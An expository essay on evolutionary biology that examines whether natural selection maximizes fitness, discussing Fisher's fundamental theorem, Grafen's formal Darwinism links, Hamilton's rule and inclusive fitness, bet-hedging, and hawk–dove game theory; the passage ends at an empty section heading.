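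Fisher treated anything that alters an allele's average effect as a change in the environment, including changes in the other genes that accompany it. On Price's reading, selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. Because those conditions keep changing, he thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise. Price found the theorem correct but disappointing, and hoped someone would find a theorem about fitness measured against a fixed standard.

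### Whether the partial change is due to selection

The partial change is never negative. If it is also selection's contribution to the change in mean fitness, then MAX-B is true after all, because selection always acts to raise mean fitness, even when something else lowers it by more.

Frank defends Fisher's way of isolating this contribution. We can study selection separately from the mating and recombination that rearrange alleles into new genotypes, just as we can study gravity separately from the path of a falling object, which also depends on friction and starting position. Frank compares this to gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter of a network according to the effect of changing that parameter alone. The comparison is a good one, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee improvement either, because a step that is too large can increase the loss.

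Grafen offers a test instead. If all genotypes have the same fitness, selection's contribution must be zero. Suppose the numbers 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in the table are heights, and everyone leaves the same number of offspring. The partial change in mean height is then zero, as the test requires. But random mating still lowers mean height by 0.004, because the population didn't start with the genotype proportions that random mating produces. Grafen concludes that changes of this kind, which come from how alleles are combined, aren't due to selection. He also excludes later changes in the fitness of each genotype, because selection acts only on current fitness.

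He has another good reason for not relying on the total change in mean fitness. If food or space keeps a population at a constant size, its mean fitness is always 1, so the total change is zero however quickly the population is adapting.

Ewens and Birch deny that the partial change is the part due to selection. Average effects often depend on allele frequencies, so when selection changes the frequencies it also changes the average effects, and the partial change leaves out that second change.

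Grafen's own figures support them. One round of random mating brings the genotypes in his example to proportions that would stay constant without selection. Yet in the next generation, mean fitness rises by 0.00012 more than the partial change. Grafen attributes this excess to the genotype changes that accompany selection's effect on allele frequencies. It is only about 1% of the total, but selection caused it. His test therefore shows only that some of what Fisher left out isn't due to selection.

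Okasha has proposed repairing the principle by describing the partial change as the result of selection acting in a constant environment. The environment has to include the rest of the genome, which makes some sense if we consider a single allele. Birch replies that when genes interact, selection can't act in a constant environment of this kind, because it changes the genotypes and therefore the environment. The repaired principle then amounts to the claim that selection raises mean fitness when such complications are absent, which biologists already knew.

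Ewens has suggested a more modest interpretation, that the partial change is what we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. According to *A Historical Study on Ronald Aylmer Fisher's "Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection"*, he later argued, in 2024, that the theorem is flawed and should be dropped from the scientific literature.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* defends the theorem as a proposal to define both "fitness" and "due to natural selection" in a particular way, which gives a powerful result if both definitions are accepted. Frank sees no way to settle whether isolating a force like this is helpful or misleading, and recommends understanding both views. Under either view, the partial change in mean fitness due to natural selection can be positive in every generation while mean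 fitness itself falls.

### When mean fitness does rise

Mean fitness rises reliably under some conditions, such as when a single gene affects fitness, individuals mate at random, genotypes differ only in survival, and the fitness of each genotype doesn't depend on how common the others are. Birch notes that under these conditions the stable equilibria are also maxima of mean fitness, so MAX-A and MAX-B both hold.

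The result extends to two genes if there is no epistasis, meaning that each gene adds or subtracts the same amount of fitness regardless of the other. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* credits Ewens with proving in 1969 that mean fitness then always increases until the population reaches equilibrium. Recombination still breaks up combinations of alleles, but this doesn't lower mean fitness because no combination adds more fitness than its alleles add separately.

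In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) proves that variance in fitness also determines how fast types' shares of the population change, at least for types that reproduce by copying. The speed is calculated using a measure of distance from information theory, and the result holds even when each type's fitness depends on the numbers of all the others. Because the result concerns only the speed of evolution, mean fitness may be rising or falling at the time.

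Birch thinks biologists should stop looking for a maximization principle that holds everywhere and instead use the special conditions under which selection does maximize fitness. Some traits come close to the best available option. If selection produced such a trait by maximizing fitness, something like those conditions must have held in the past, and researchers can look for evidence of how the species' ancestors mated and inherited the trait.

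## Grafen's formal link between selection and optimization

The results about mean fitness don't justify field biologists' assumption that individuals act as if maximizing their own fitness. In 1999 the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen began a long attempt to justify it mathematically, which he calls the formal Darwinism project. In *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?* (2019), Grafen treats the fundamental theorem as Fisher's own version of this project.

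Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, calls the idea that mean fitness rises a "false trail". Models of mean fitness compare whole populations with different mixtures of genotypes, and a bird can't choose among populations the way it might choose between laying four eggs and five. He concludes that examples of falling mean fitness don't bear on what field biologists believe. He seems right about what field biologists mean, but he still has to show that selection has some connection with the best choice for an individual.

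### Alleles on one side, options on the other

*A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen, 2002) connects the mathematics used to track changes in allele frequencies with the mathematics used to rank an organism's possible actions.

To track alleles, Grafen gives every individual a p-score. The simplest p-score is the frequency of an allele within the individual, so an animal with two copies scores 1, an animal with one copy scores 1/2 and an animal with none scores 0. Weighted sums of these frequencies also count as p-scores, which makes it possible to represent the inherited part of a trait that many genes affect, such as height. If parents pass on their alleles fairly, the transmission term of the Price equation averages out to zero, and

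expected change in average p-score = Cov(p, v)

where p is an individual's p-score and v its expected relative fitness. Fitness here means the number of successful gametes, which are the eggs or sperm that contribute to the next generation.

This equation describes exactly what happens to alleles, but it doesn't represent what an animal might have done instead. To represent those alternatives, Grafen borrows the optimization program from economics. It consists of an option set X, which contains the phenotypes available to the organism, and a maximand g, the quantity used to rank them. Solving the program means finding the x in X with the highest g(x). One of his examples is an animal that feeds in one patch of food after another. Its options are the lengths of time it could stay in a patch, and the maximand is the rate at which it gains energy. We can write down this program without claiming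 that the animal solves it.

Grafen's full version allows for luck and information. An option can be a rule for responding to cues, within limits: a stag may be able to respond to a rainy summer by changing when it feeds, but not by changing the size of its skeleton. The quantity maximized is expected relative fitness, which is calculated by dividing the individual's number of successful gametes by the population average in each possible circumstance, then averaging over the circumstances.

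Dividing offspring number by the population average can reverse the ranking in Robson's lotteries, where all A-choosers get the same number of offspring, either 1 or 9, and each B-chooser independently gets 1 or 8. In a large population split evenly between the two types, the average individual has 6.75 offspring in a good year for A and 2.75 in a bad one. Relative fitness therefore averages 0.85 for A-choosers and 1.15 for B-choosers, because offspring count for more in years when others have few. This maximand predicts only the expected change over one generation. When A-choosers are very rare, it slightly favors them, although B-choosers still win in the long run.

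Two more definitions connect the alleles to the options. There is scope for selection when we should expect the average of some possible p-score to change. Possible p-scores include numbers we assign to individuals as though they had alleles of an imaginary gene. We can always give higher numbers to fitter individuals, so there is scope for selection whenever individuals differ in expected relative fitness. There is potential for positive selection when the option set contains a phenotype that would spread if some individuals had it.

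### The four links

Grafen proves four statements:

1. If every individual has an optimal phenotype, there is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection.
2. If every individual falls short of the optimum but all do equally well, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
3. If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every allele's frequency equals its covariance with the value of the maximand that individuals attain.
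4. If there is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection, every individual has an optimal phenotype.

To see why they hold, suppose ten animals leave two descendants each. No p-score can covary with a number that is the same for everyone, so there is no scope for selection. Now let one animal switch to an option that yields three descendants, and give it a p-score of 1 and the others 0. The average p-score rises from 1/10 (10%) to 3/21 (about 14%). So there is potential for positive selection if a better option exists, but if none exists, no switch can raise the animal's share.

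When the animals differ in fitness, we can use fitness itself as the p-score. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is positive, so there is scope for selection. The rest of the statement about differing individuals is the Price equation again. The final link follows by elimination. The animals must be all optimal, all equally short of the optimum, or different in fitness, and only an all-optimal population has neither scope nor potential.

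Grafen expects some readers to find these links obvious. He replies that they seem obvious only to people who already think of selection as optimizing, an idea he wants to justify rather than assume. The links hold for any number of genes, however those genes interact, and the maximand is the same for every trait the genes affect. Grafen therefore expects an animal's liver, kidneys and brain to work together as if they had a common goal, which is close to what Okasha calls unity of purpose.

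### What the proof assumes

Grafen assumes that there is no mutation and that meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair, so each of a parent's two alleles is equally likely to end up in a successful gamete. The genes must also share one pattern of inheritance, because genes on the X chromosome, for instance, can have a different maximand from genes on the other chromosomes.

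The link also assumes that every individual faces the same optimization problem. Lightning may kill one of two identical twins and spare the other, as long as both had the same chance of being struck. The assumption fails if the bearers of one allele tend to live in better places, or if some offspring get better parental care.

Finally, an individual's number of successful gametes can't depend on the phenotypes of others. This excludes social behavior and frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it and other types are. Grafen later extended the links to social behavior by making the quantity maximized inclusive fitness, which adds an individual's effects on its relatives. Birch describes the work on frequency dependence as largely unfinished. He reports that Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current mix of phenotypes as part of the environment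 everyone shares. The links can then hold, but an option that is best in this generation may not be best in the next, when the mix has changed.

Grafen assumes there is no mutation, which may seem odd in a theory of evolution. He thinks a realistically small mutation rate wouldn't change the results much. That is plausible for allele frequencies in the next generation, which the links describe. But as Birch points out, mutation has a large effect on which phenotypes evolve over longer periods.

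### Two awkward populations

Sickle-cell anemia meets the assumptions, yet selection leaves most people without the best phenotype. Suppose that people with no copies of the sickle allele have a fitness of 0.8 because of malaria, people with one copy have a fitness of 1, and people with two copies leave no children. If q is the frequency of the sickle allele and people mate at random, a normal allele has an average fitness of 0.8(1 − q) + q, and a sickle allele has an average fitness of 1 − q. These are equal when q is 1/6, and selection then stops changing the allele frequencies.

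| Copies of the sickle allele | Share at birth | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 27.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0 |

Mean fitness is 0.83, the highest possible with these two alleles and random mating. But only 28% of people have the best phenotype, which requires one copy of each allele. They can't reliably pass it on, because half the children of two such people will have two copies of the same allele.

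Grafen's links all remain true here. People differ in fitness, so the third link applies. The covariance between fitness and the sickle allele is zero, and the allele's frequency stays constant, as the link requires. There is still scope for selection, because we can imagine a gene whose alleles covary with fitness. There is also potential for selection, because, as Grafen notes, an allele that gave its bearers the same phenotype as people with one sickle copy would spread. With these numbers, it would become about 20% more common each generation while it was rare.

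Now suppose everyone starts with exactly one copy of the sickle allele. Every individual has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the children have no copies, half have one and a quarter have two. Mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.7. The allele's frequency is still 50% among the newborns, so the prediction of no change in allele frequencies is correct. Selection then starts to reduce the allele's frequency toward 1/6, and the population never returns to a state in which everyone has one copy.

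Grafen himself pointed out both kinds of case. He replies that selection designs organisms by changing allele frequencies, whereas mating and the reshuffling of alleles into new genotypes contribute nothing to design. This may be a good account of where adaptations come from, but biologists in the field observe phenotypes, which depend on how the alleles are combined.

### Objections and replies

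Field biologists would like to know that when selection has brought a population to a stable equilibrium, its members are doing the best they can. Birch argues that Grafen hasn't shown this, because a population can be at a stable equilibrium and still have scope and potential for selection, as the usual sickle-cell population does. Lacking both doesn't guarantee stability either, since a population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell allele has no scope or potential for selection but isn't stable.

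Birch also denies that the links show populations moving toward the optimum. In a biological version of rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to another, so the types can replace one another in an endless cycle. Alleles that covary with fitness spread at every step, but the improvements don't accumulate. This example requires frequency dependence, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. Grafen's original proof excludes frequency dependence, so the sickle-cell case is stronger evidence against a general tendency toward the optimum.

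Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, argue that field biologists assume that enough different phenotypes are available for selection to find a good one, and that genetics won't stop the best of them from taking over. Grafen's proof supports neither assumption. His option set can be as small as we like, and the links would remain true even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and left organisms poorly adapted.

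Grafen describes cases like sickle-cell anemia as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte question his grounds for this, since genes often interact. They accept that the success of research based on fitness maximization may show that such cases are rare. But then that success justifies the assumption that fitness is maximized, and Grafen's formal links add nothing to the justification. I think this is the most damaging of the objections, because it holds even if all his mathematics is correct.

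It is also hard to answer by proving more theorems of the same kind, since they too would have to hold in the badly adapted world.

Grafen responded by distinguishing links that hold substantively from links that hold trivially, that is, only because their "if" part is false. For example, the link that begins "if every individual has an optimal phenotype" holds trivially in the sickle-cell population, where some individuals have suboptimal phenotypes. He suggested that field biologists need the links to hold substantively. But in any population, individuals are either all optimal, all equally short of the optimum, or unequal in how close they come to it. Okasha and Paternotte point out that two of the first three links must therefore hold trivially in every population, including those where fitness is maximized.

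Other commentators challenged the project in the same journal issue, according to abstracts listed on PhilArchive. Warren Ewens objected to the repeated claim in Grafen's papers that selection maximizes fitness. Sahotra Sarkar argued that frequency-dependent selection typically doesn't maximize mean fitness and probably doesn't maximize anything closely related to it. Grafen's distinction between populations and individuals answers the point about mean fitness, but not the rest of Sarkar's objection, because the 2002 proof leaves out frequency dependence.

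In his reply to the commentators, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admits that he somewhat oversold the project, particularly on whether it covers all design in organisms. He emphatically rejects every claim of substantive technical error. He leaves open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design at all.

He also welcomes Okasha and Paternotte's proposal to use the links as axioms that any acceptable definition of fitness must satisfy. This use doesn't require the links to show that organisms are well adapted, which they fail to do. Biologists have long disagreed about how to define fitness, and the axioms are surprisingly restrictive, because any two measures that satisfy them can differ only by a constant. If two quantities both satisfy the link for populations whose members differ, they must have the same covariance with every possible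 p-score. The difference between them then has zero covariance with every p-score, so it must be the same for every individual.

### The streetcar argument

In 1996, the biologist Peter Hammerstein gave another defense of fitness maximization, which relies on the mutations that Grafen leaves out. Birch quotes his comparison of an evolving population to a streetcar. The streetcar may make several temporary stops that depend on genetic details before it reaches a final stop that depends mainly on how well the phenotypes perform.

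The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, because a mutation might eventually produce an allele that protects against malaria without causing anemia in people with two copies. That allele would spread, and the population would leave the equilibrium. The process could repeat until no available mutation offered an improvement. Hammerstein argues that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium, where each individual's phenotype is a best response to what the others are doing. Mean fitness may still be low there, as it is when everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

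The argument shows how a genetic obstacle can disappear, but not that it will. The right mutation has to occur, which depends on the mutation rate and on what changes the organism's genes can produce. The environment also has to stay much the same while the population moves from one equilibrium to the next. If malaria disappeared before the better allele arose, for example, that allele would no longer have an advantage. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who proved related results, expect populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium rather than a long-term one.

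Grafen can't simply add this argument to his own. Birch notes that without mutation, an equilibrium that depends on a genetic obstacle is no less stable than one where every phenotype is optimal.

### Maximization trait by trait

We can't tell from theory how often obstacles disappear in nature, so Birch would reverse the order of Grafen's project and look for the special conditions under which selection does maximize fitness. Grafen looks for links that hold under as few assumptions as possible, while Birch would start with a particular optimization program and ask what it would take for selection to produce organisms that reliably solve it. The answer might include limits on who mates with whom, how individuals affect one another, how often mutations arise and how easily they can change the trait. Grafen had similarly acknowledged in 2008 that predicting whether a population will become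 optimal requires further assumptions about how it evolves.

The result would be a set of conditional maximization principles, each of which biologists could test on a particular trait. For example, if a bird species laid close to the best number of eggs, biologists could check whether food supplies and predators had stayed similar for long enough, and whether mothers that laid the best number tended to have daughters that did the same.

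## Which measure of fitness organisms could be said to maximize

Biologists measure fitness in several ways, so the claim that a bird maximizes its fitness is incomplete until we say which measure we mean. The measures lead to different predictions when the environment changes from year to year or when relatives affect one another's reproduction.

### Good years and bad years

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and adults die after breeding. A risky type leaves 4 offspring per individual in good years and 0.2 in bad ones, while a steady type leaves 1.2 every year. The risky type's average, or arithmetic mean, is 2.1. But populations grow by multiplication, so a good year and a bad year together multiply the risky type's numbers by 4 × 0.2, or 0.8. Its geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would have the same effect, is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. After ten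 good and ten bad years, 1,000 risky individuals would become about 107, while 1,000 steady ones would become about 38,000.

The arithmetic mean correctly gives the expected number of risky individuals. After twenty years of unpredictable weather, that number is 2.1²⁰ times the starting number, or about 2.8 million times. But more than a third of that figure comes from the one-in-a-million chance that all twenty years are good.

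Grafen's maximand, expected relative fitness, gives a different answer again, as the table shows.

| Measure | Risky type | Steady type |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Expected relative fitness, types equally common | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Expected relative fitness, risky type very rare | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, accept that Grafen's arithmetic mean can describe selection even where other biologists would use a geometric mean. But the arithmetic mean's ranking of the types depends on how common each type is, as with Robson's lotteries.

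Biologists call a trait bet-hedging if it raises a type's geometric mean fitness while lowering its arithmetic mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* describes two main forms. In the conservative form, individuals take the low-risk option every year, as the steady type does. In the diversifying form, individuals with the same genes do different things, so no single kind of year ruins them all.

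Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert spread their germination over several years. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, this is the classic example of bet-hedging, and field research has clearly demonstrated it in these plants.

An invented example shows why it can help for some seeds to stay dormant. Suppose that good and bad years are equally common, that a germinating seed leaves 4 new seeds in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, the lineage shrinks, with a geometric mean growth factor of 0.89 per year. If none do, it shrinks by 10% a year. But if half germinate, the lineage multiplies by 2.45 in good years and 0.55 in bad ones, so it grows, with a geometric mean of 1.16, even though its arithmetic mean is 1.5, compared with 2.1 when every seed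 germinates.

The geometric mean also has limits, because it measures long-run growth and a run of bad years can wipe out a small population first. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that survival also depends on how much the growth rate varies. This is consistent with an earlier study in which, at population sizes of about a hundred, a slightly higher geometric mean did not make a type more likely to take over.

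### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favors animals that give up offspring of their own to help others. Suppose an allele makes its bearers help their partners. Let p be 1 for an individual with the allele and 0 for one without it, and let q be the same for its partner. Helping costs the helper c offspring and gives the partner b more, so an individual's number of offspring is

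W = W₀ − cp + bq

where W₀ is the number it would have without any helping. If offspring inherit the allele exactly, the Price equation makes the change in the allele's frequency equal to Cov(W, p) divided by mean fitness. Substituting for W gives

change in frequency = [b Cov(q, p) − c Var(p)] / mean fitness

Relatedness, r, is Cov(q, p) divided by Var(p), so

change in frequency = (rb − c) Var(p) / mean fitness

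The allele therefore spreads if and only if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, note that r also equals the probability that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the probability that a non-helper's partner is a helper. This difference determined whether cooperation spread in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

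r is usually 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. An allele that causes its carrier to give up 1 offspring so that a sibling has 3 more will spread if the recipients are full siblings (1.5 > 1) but not if they are half-siblings (0.75 < 1).

### Inclusive fitness as the organism's goal

Hamilton also looked for a quantity that individuals would behave as if they were maximizing, and he called it inclusive fitness. To calculate it, we start with the number of adult offspring an individual has and remove the effects of its social environment. We then add its effects on the number of offspring other individuals have, each multiplied by its relatedness to the individual affected. A helper's inclusive fitness is W₀ − c + rb, and a non-helper's is W₀.

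The help an individual receives doesn't appear in either sum. If it did, we would count the same offspring twice, once for the parent and once for the helper. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) illustrates the error with full siblings. Suppose b is 1.5 and c is 1. Bearers of an allele for helping lose 1 offspring by helping and gain 0.75 on average from siblings who also carry it. Adding another 0.75 for the help they give brings the total to +0.5, which makes the allele look beneficial. The correct total is −0.25, so the allele declines.

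Leaving out the help received also lets an individual change its inclusive fitness by changing its own behavior, a point that Levin and Grafen (2019) take from Stuart West and Andy Gardner in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. They argue that an animal can't appear designed to maximize its number of offspring, because it can't change how helpful its siblings are. Hamilton had shown that average inclusive fitness rises under weak selection, and in 2006 Grafen extended his own links between selection and optimization to inclusive fitness.

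Average inclusive fitness can rise without animals leaving more offspring, as Lehmann and Rousset show. Suppose everyone starts with 5 offspring, and a selfish allele gives its bearer 1 more but leaves a neighbor with 3 fewer. If relatedness is 0.1, the allele changes its bearer's inclusive fitness by 1 − 0.1 × 3, or +0.7, so it spreads. Once everyone has it, average inclusive fitness by Hamilton's accounting is up from 5 to 5.7, but the average number of offspring is down from 5 to 3.

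Biologists still disagree about how much of the social environment's effect to remove when calculating inclusive fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions imagined a species in which one member of each pair breeds, and produces 2 offspring only if the other helps. If we remove the offspring due to the partner's help, the breeder's inclusive fitness is 0 and the helper's is 2r, where r is their relatedness, so every animal should prefer to help. They rightly found this absurd and proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring and adds its effects on relatives.

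Wild and West reply that we should remove only the social effects that differ from the population average. Under this rule, an animal that switches from breeding to helping loses 2 and gains 2r, so it does better to breed unless its partner is a clone. They add that folk inclusive fitness counts offspring twice. Fromhage and Jennions had suggested correcting for this by asking what would have happened if only the actor had behaved differently. In Wild and West's model of young animals leaving home, that correction recovers inclusive fitness.

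Wild and West seem right that modelers haven't used the concept literally, though the literal reading is understandable because Hamilton wrote that we should remove "all components" due to the social environment. With the correction, the dispute is more about how to count fitness than about what animals will do.

### When costs and benefits don't add up

A more serious dispute followed a 2010 paper in *Nature* by Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) reports that both sides accept that selection can favor helping relatives, but disagree about whether Hamilton's concepts explain much.

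The critics argue that inclusive fitness makes sense only if we can divide an individual's offspring into separate amounts, each caused by one actor. Birch agrees, and adds that the amount an actor contributes mustn't depend on the recipient's genes. Real animals easily violate this second condition. For instance, an animal that gives alarm calls reveals its position to predators, and so may benefit less from the calls of others.

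Some defenders replied that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". They relied on a version of Hamilton's rule in which b and c are the slopes of a straight-line fit to data on offspring numbers. This version always gives the right direction of change, but only because it redescribes a change already known. Birch compares it to saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if she wins more than 269 electoral votes. He still finds it useful for sorting explanations, since anyone explaining how selection spread a trait that reduces its bearers' own reproduction must also explain why the bearers were related to those they helped.

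van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, shows that being always true can't single out this version. We can fit curves and interactions as well as straight lines, and each choice produces its own rule that is equally exact. Even a rule that ignores partners altogether gets the direction of change right. Van Veelen recommends choosing the model that fits the data, and treats coefficients that shift as the population changes as a sign of a poor choice. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, gives the example of help that is most useful in moderate amounts, where the slope of a straight line tells us little.

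This leaves open whether individuals act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens examine that question with a two-player game in which each player gets an extra payoff if both help. Suppose helping costs the helper 2 offspring (c) and gives the other player 3 (b), relatedness (r) is 1/2, and the extra payoff is 0.4 offspring. The table shows how an individual's number of offspring changes.

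| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Individual helps | 1.4 | −2 |
| Individual doesn't help | 3 | 0 |

If almost everyone helps, a helper gets 1.4. A rare non-helper meets its own type half the time and averages 1.5, so non-helpers spread. Helpers do even worse when they are rare.

A rational agent who values her partner's offspring at half her own does better by helping if her partner helps. Helping is then worth 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1 to her, and not helping is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Two such agents could therefore settle into helping each other, even though selection eliminates helping.

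Another agent cares only about her own offspring but assumes a 50% chance that her partner will copy her. If her partner would otherwise help, she expects a payoff of 1.4 from helping and 1.5 from not helping, so she doesn't help, which is the choice selection favors. Okasha and Martens show that when costs and benefits simply add up, this agent and the previous one always make the same choice. In such cases, we can't tell from an animal's behavior which of the two goals to attribute to it.

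### Inclusive fitness as an approximation

Levin and Grafen object that adding a share of the partner's whole payoff counts offspring twice, so the result isn't Hamilton's inclusive fitness. They also argue that real mutations seldom turn a helper into a complete non-helper. A typical mutant might help slightly less often, and a relative with the same mutation would rarely withhold help on the same occasion.

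In the game above, whether a mutation spreads depends on its size. In a population where everyone always helps, a rare mutant that helps 90% of the time averages 1.392 offspring and dies out, but one that never helps averages 1.5 and spreads. The agent who values her partner's offspring at half her own would prefer always helping to either alternative, so her preferences match selection only for the smaller mutation.

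Birch uses an argument of Fisher's to defend concentrating on small mutations. If we turn a microscope's focusing knob at random, a tiny turn has a 50% chance of improving the focus, while a large turn will probably overshoot. Complex adaptations should therefore come mostly from small changes. The geneticist Motoo Kimura objected that small improvements often disappear by chance. H. Allen Orr later showed that the first steps toward an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought and the later ones smaller. If so, inclusive fitness should be a better guide to how selection refines a trait than to how the trait begins.

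Levin and Grafen also defend inclusive fitness on practical grounds. A field biologist can watch who helps whom and estimate b, c and r without knowing anyone's genotype. If chances to help were rare, comparing the offspring of helpers and non-helpers would mislead her. Helping would have reduced the number of offspring the helpers had, while relatives who carried the same allele and received the help would count as non-helpers. But Levin and Grafen concede that biologists usually can't test whether inclusive fitness is at its maximum, and instead assume that it is in order to test other hypotheses.

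### Lineages and preferences

Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, show that invasion fitness needs no such approximation. Invasion fitness is the long-run factor by which a rare mutant's lineage multiplies in each life cycle. When no mutant can invade a population, the established trait has the highest invasion fitness of the available traits. Like the growth rate of the desert seeds, invasion fitness is a property of a lineage rather than of any individual in it. Lehmann and Rousset find that individuals appear to maximize their own inclusive fitness only when selection is weak and everyone else is doing the same.

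Sometimes we can construct a quantity for individuals to maximize, but it has no clear biological meaning. In one of Lehmann and Rousset's earlier models, each animal sacrifices itself with probability z, and its expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + ay), where y is its neighbor's probability of self-sacrifice and a is the value of the help. If a is 4 and relatedness is 1/2, z evolves to 1/6. This value maximizes (1 − z)√(1 + 4z), but that expression isn't any animal's expected number of offspring. The average number of offspring would be highest if z were 3/8.

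Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, asked what goals would make rational agents behave as evolved animals do. For weak selection, they found a goal with three parts: the individual's own payoff, the payoff its group would get if everyone acted as it does, and the difference between its own payoff and its neighbors'. The last part matters because neighbors may compete for the same places to live and breed. They found no simple goal that works in general when selection is strong.

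### The modeler's choice

The measure of fitness that an organism is said to maximize is partly the modeler's choice. If two measures rank an animal's options in the same order, they predict the same behavior, and choosing between them is a matter of convenience. In other cases, the right choice depends on facts about the population, such as how much conditions vary from year to year, whether the benefits of helping are additive, and how large the effects of mutations tend to be. Someone who says that an organism maximizes its fitness is relying on assumptions about all of these.

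To find out which measure of fitness fits best, biologists need cases where the measures rank strategies differently, such as seed dormancy in desert plants. A plant that keeps half its seeds dormant has low arithmetic mean fitness but high geometric mean fitness, and over many years the geometric mean better predicts which plants will persist.

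## Selection when success depends on what others do

When two animals compete for food, each one's success depends on what the other does, unlike a dormant seed's, which depends mostly on the weather. The animals' success therefore depends on how common each behavior is, which makes selection frequency-dependent. Grafen's original proof doesn't cover this case. Under such selection, average fitness can fall even if offspring are exact copies of their parents, without the recombination at work in Moran's model.

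### Hawks and doves

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to study animal fights. In the hawk–dove game that grew out of this work, two animals compete for a prize that gives the winner 2 extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injured hawk has 4 fewer offspring. A dove makes threats but retreats from a real attack. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4, for an average of −1. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

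| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, hawks average 2 − 3p and doves average 1 − p. Hawks do better when p is below 1/2 and doves do better when it is above, so the population settles at half hawks and half doves, where both types average 0.5.

In a population of only doves, every animal would get 1. When a fraction p of the animals are hawks, the average payoff is 1 − 2p², so it falls steadily as hawks spread from near zero to one half, and selection alone causes the fall. Yet once hawks make up half the population, no animal could do better by switching, so the population is at a Nash equilibrium, like the one where everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

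### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. Let E(S, T) be the payoff to an animal that uses strategy S against one that uses T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

Rare mutants almost always meet the common type, so they fail if they do worse against it than it does against itself. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on their rare encounters with other mutants.

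A Nash equilibrium requires only that E(S, S) be at least as large as E(T, S). Every evolutionarily stable strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, but some Nash equilibria aren't evolutionarily stable.

Playing hawk half the time passes the test. Every mutant gets 0.5 against this strategy, the same payoff the strategy gets against itself. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the half-and-half strategy gets 1.5 − 2q, while the mutant gets 1 − 2q² against its own type. The difference is 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive for every mutant.

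The definition doesn't guarantee that a population will ever reach such a strategy, so Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (2011), prefer to call it evolutionarily "steady".

### Branching points

Selection can also bring a population to a trait that is the worst one to have there. Suppose we measure birds' beaks by how far they are from the size best suited to the commonest seeds, so that this size is 0. In a population where every beak has size x, let a rare mutant with size y grow in number at the rate (y − x)(y − 3x). (The formula is invented, but it behaves like more realistic models.)

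If every bird has beak size 1, a mutant at 0.9 has a growth rate of 0.21 and spreads, while a mutant at 1.1 has a rate of −0.19 and disappears. Beaks therefore shrink toward 0. If every bird starts at −1, beaks grow toward 0 for the same reason. But once every bird is at 0, a mutant with beak size y has a growth rate of y², which is positive whether its beak is larger or smaller. This is because the other birds are all competing for the same seeds, so a bird that eats something slightly different does better.

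This is called an evolutionary branching point because the population can then split into two types that evolve apart. Birch notes that these points attract nearby populations even though they are fitness minima. The claim that populations come to rest at fitness peaks therefore fails even if we restrict it to equilibria that attract nearby populations.

The theory behind branching points makes strong assumptions. *Adaptive dynamics* (Metz, 2012) lists clonal reproduction, rare mutations and small mutational effects among them. In a sexual species, large-beaked and small-beaked birds could keep interbreeding and producing medium-beaked young, which would make a split harder.

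### Cycles

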